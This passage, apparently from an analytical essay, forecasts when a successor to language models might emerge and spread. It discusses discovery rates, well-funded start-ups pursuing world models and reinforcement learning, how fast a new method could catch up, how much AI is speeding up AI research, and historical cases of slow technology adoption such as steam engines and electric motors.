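He concludes that even a sceptic should see a 25 per cent chance of the discovery within three to five years, which is about as long as many believers in language models expect to wait for general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that general intelligence is far off. But he doesn't mention that the same rule gives a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 81 years for a discovery comparable to the transformer.

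The starting date matters a great deal, as the first and last rows show. Even the date of a single discovery is uncertain. For example, researchers added attention to translation networks in 2014, and counting from then would raise the median for the transformer from 9 years to 12.

There are also very few cases. Alexander's list has three changes at least as large as the transformer, including the transformer itself, in the about 70 years since the first neural networks of the 1950s. If such changes arrive at random at a constant rate of one every 23 years, the median wait for the next is 16 years, and there is a one-in-four chance that it comes within 7 years. But with only three events, the rate is very uncertain, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from one every 8 years to one every 113 years.

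The list leaves out searches that failed, such as the attempt to replace optical lithography with X-ray lithography. A discovery as important as the transformer also might not supply the ability that language models lack. If only half of such discoveries would supply it, the constant-rate estimate doubles to a median of 32 years, with a one-in-four chance of one within 13 years.

Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts, because AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. He calls the law's estimate "a useful upper bound". This claim is too strong, because extra researchers shorten the search for alternatives only if they work on it, and most may be improving language models instead.

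The missing method may also exist already, as neural networks did long before they worked well for speech. LeCun introduced JEPA in 2022. If it turns out to be the right design, the first delay ended four years ago and only development remains.

### Who is searching now

Alexander thinks leading AI companies won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try out proposals they already have. But work on jets began well before piston engines stopped improving, and several new companies are already looking for a successor to the language model.

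LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had no product or research results of its own when investors valued it at $3.5 billion in March, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it is starting with fundamental research, unlike start-ups that release a product in three months. Outsiders can't easily tell how far it has got. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report from September, names AMI as the leading example of secrecy among these companies.

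The published models are small. In December 2025 LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI released VL-JEPA, which answers questions about images and has 1.6 billion parameters. LeMagIT reports that it matched the best conventional models of about 2 billion parameters on visual tasks, with almost three times fewer decoding operations (the steps that turn its internal descriptions into text). That efficiency is useful, but it doesn't show that the design will still do well at the size of the leading language models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that support the theory behind JEPA but report that current models are still brittle.

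Other companies working on world models have raised money too. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February and that General Intuition raised $134 million last year. World Labs already sells a product to designers and architects.

David Silver, who led much of the work on Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs, relies on reinforcement learning instead. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Silver wants agents that discover things for themselves and keep adapting for months or years.

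Sutton, who wrote the 2025 paper with Silver on learning from experience, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". If he is right, one of the main obstacles to training a model after its release can be overcome.

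Two former OpenAI researchers run similar companies. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is exploring approaches beyond language models, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation to work on continuous learning. Tworek says a company as commercial as OpenAI can no longer do such fundamental research, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim fits Alexander's view of the leading companies.

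These companies are well funded for research, though AMI and Ineffable have each raised only about a tenth of OpenAI's reported training costs. They disagree about what is missing, which makes it more likely that one of them is right but also means that most of the money may go to methods that fail.

### Developing it until it wins

Richard Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for patterns in how major technologies arrived. Two of the patterns he found are relevant to the second delay. The first version of a technology is almost always terrible, and improvement then speeds up.

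Atlantic crossings illustrate both points. The first ship to cross under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first aircraft to fly across non-stop took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. But the average speed under sail had taken roughly 300 years to double, while steamships doubled their speed in about 50 years and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. The rate of improvement rose even more for artificial light sources. Their greatest intensity doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960.

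Korzekwa says these patterns are impressions he has not rigorously checked, and thinks it about 50 per cent likely that at least one is mostly wrong. He gives Moore's law as a counterexample, because computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes of technology. His sample came from a project that looked for sudden jumps in performance. When a commenter objected that this leaves out technologies that arrived gradually, such as computers and guns, he said the objection was basically right.

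Machine translation fits the patterns, because neural systems went from worst to best in a year. Speech recognition fits less well, since neural networks took two decades to catch up.

How long a new method takes to catch up also depends on whether the old one is still improving. Suppose that the new method starts *k* doublings behind, and that performance doubles every *d*<sub>new</sub> years with the new method and every *d*<sub>old</sub> years with the old one. The new method draws level after

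*k* / (1/*d*<sub>new</sub> − 1/*d*<sub>old</sub>) years.

A method that starts at a sixteenth of the old one's performance is four doublings behind. If its performance doubles every six months and the old method's doubles every year, catching up takes four years. If the old method has stalled, catching up takes two. A successor could therefore overtake language models more easily after they had reached a limit, although investors might also be less willing to pay for AI research by then.

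Alexander thinks this stage could be very short. OpenAI released ChatGPT five years after Google's researchers introduced the transformer, and he says companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the chips, so any leading company that believed in a new method could quickly train a very large model with it. He expects a new method to start where language models stop and to improve at the same rate.

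Some evidence supports his point about chips. Silver's company wants to avoid language models altogether, but it is renting the same kind of hardware that others use to train them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will use Nvidia's latest processors in Google's data centres. Unlike railways, which could not reuse their boiler shops when they switched to diesel, AI companies that switch technologies can reuse most of their hardware.

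Still, better chips can't remove the whole delay. The transformer suited existing processors because it handles all the pieces of a training text at once. A method that has to work through its experience in order would use those processors less efficiently. A robot that learns by handling objects can't practise faster than the objects move. Engineers also need time to learn how to train a new kind of network, as they did with transformers. If Korzekwa's first pattern holds, a new method will start well below the best language models, so a company would have to spend billions of dollars on something still worse than what it already sold.

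### How much of the research AI can do

AI systems might shorten both of these delays by doing some of the research. In September Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that this figure is based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

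More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above in August, and none was at level 5. To reach level 5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the ratings on internal documents and messages, so the ratings' accuracy depends on how well those records describe the work.

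The 26 per cent is a share of work and doesn't show how much faster the research goes. If AI multiplies the speed of a share *p* of the work by *s* and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up, and the same calculation applies to engineering work. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, according to The Decoder, but people still had to review it, and review had become the bottleneck. If writing code were half of the job and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast.

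Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, which is a different measure. That estimate covers only "well specified tasks", as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a reply to METR printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up research but that it was hard to say by how much.

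Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work are inconclusive. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging one's own speedup.

Some people expect a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI even sooner. Whether this happens depends on how much AI speeds up research compared with how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each generation of models takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. If each generation also makes research 1.2 times as fast, and the first takes 12 months, the second takes 15 and the third takes 19. If each makes research twice as fast, the times are 12, 9 and 7 months.

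The evidence so far doesn't show a strong feedback loop, because a very large increase in code produced a much smaller increase in the speed of research. That could change, since Claude's share of leading work grew quickly in six months and METR expects the pace to increase further by default. However, METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

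Research on a new method may benefit less from AI than routine engineering does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between fixing a fault someone else has described, working out how to reach a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. A search for a successor to the language model depends heavily on the third. If choosing what to try takes half the time and AI doubles the speed of everything else, Alexander's median of nine years drops to a little under seven. If AI doubled the speed of all the work, the median would be four and a half years.

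### Spreading through the economy

A method that works may still take decades to change the economy. Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, uses the steam engine as his main example. Newcomen built his engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives arrived only after about a century. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

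Crawford gives several reasons why steam power spread slowly. The early engine moved back and forth, so it could pump but not turn a wheel. Some factory owners used one to pump water back upstream to drive a water wheel again. The early engine also burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at coal mines, and it was as big as a small shed. Even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive, which needed high-pressure steam. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and tractors became common only with the internal combustion engine.

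Most of that century was the second delay, because engineers were still developing an engine that could do the job. Crawford's other example is closer to a case of spreading alone. Inventors had good electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but motors took about fifty years to transform factories. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of work.

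Weight and fuel supply don't delay software much, and a company can copy a finished model in minutes. Cost and reliability still matter. A hospital can't use a model that makes too many mistakes, just as a carriage builder couldn't use Newcomen's engine. Firms also have to reorganise their work. Crawford therefore guesses that the transition to AI will take decades. Some of his reasons, such as AI's scant ability to plan or check facts, have weakened since he wrote this in late 2024.

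AI adoption has been uneven so far. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and people in Nigeria 0.2 times as much. By November, use was becoming more even among American states but not among countries, according to Anthropic's next report. These figures cover only one company's product, but they show that software can spread unevenly even though it is easy to copy.

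Much of this delay comes from adopting AI for the first time, and firms would not have to repeat that part when one kind of AI replaced another. A factory that already had a motor on each machine could fit better motors without moving the machines. Similarly, a firm that has connected its records and software to a language model could connect them to a successor if the successor accepted the same kinds of instructions. Developers already adjust the software around their models each time a new one comes out.

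A successor that kept learning after its release would be harder to adopt. A hospital can test a fixed model once and rely on the results until the supplier changes the model. If the model instead learned from every patient, the hospital would have to keep testing it, and somebody would have to decide what it was allowed to retain.
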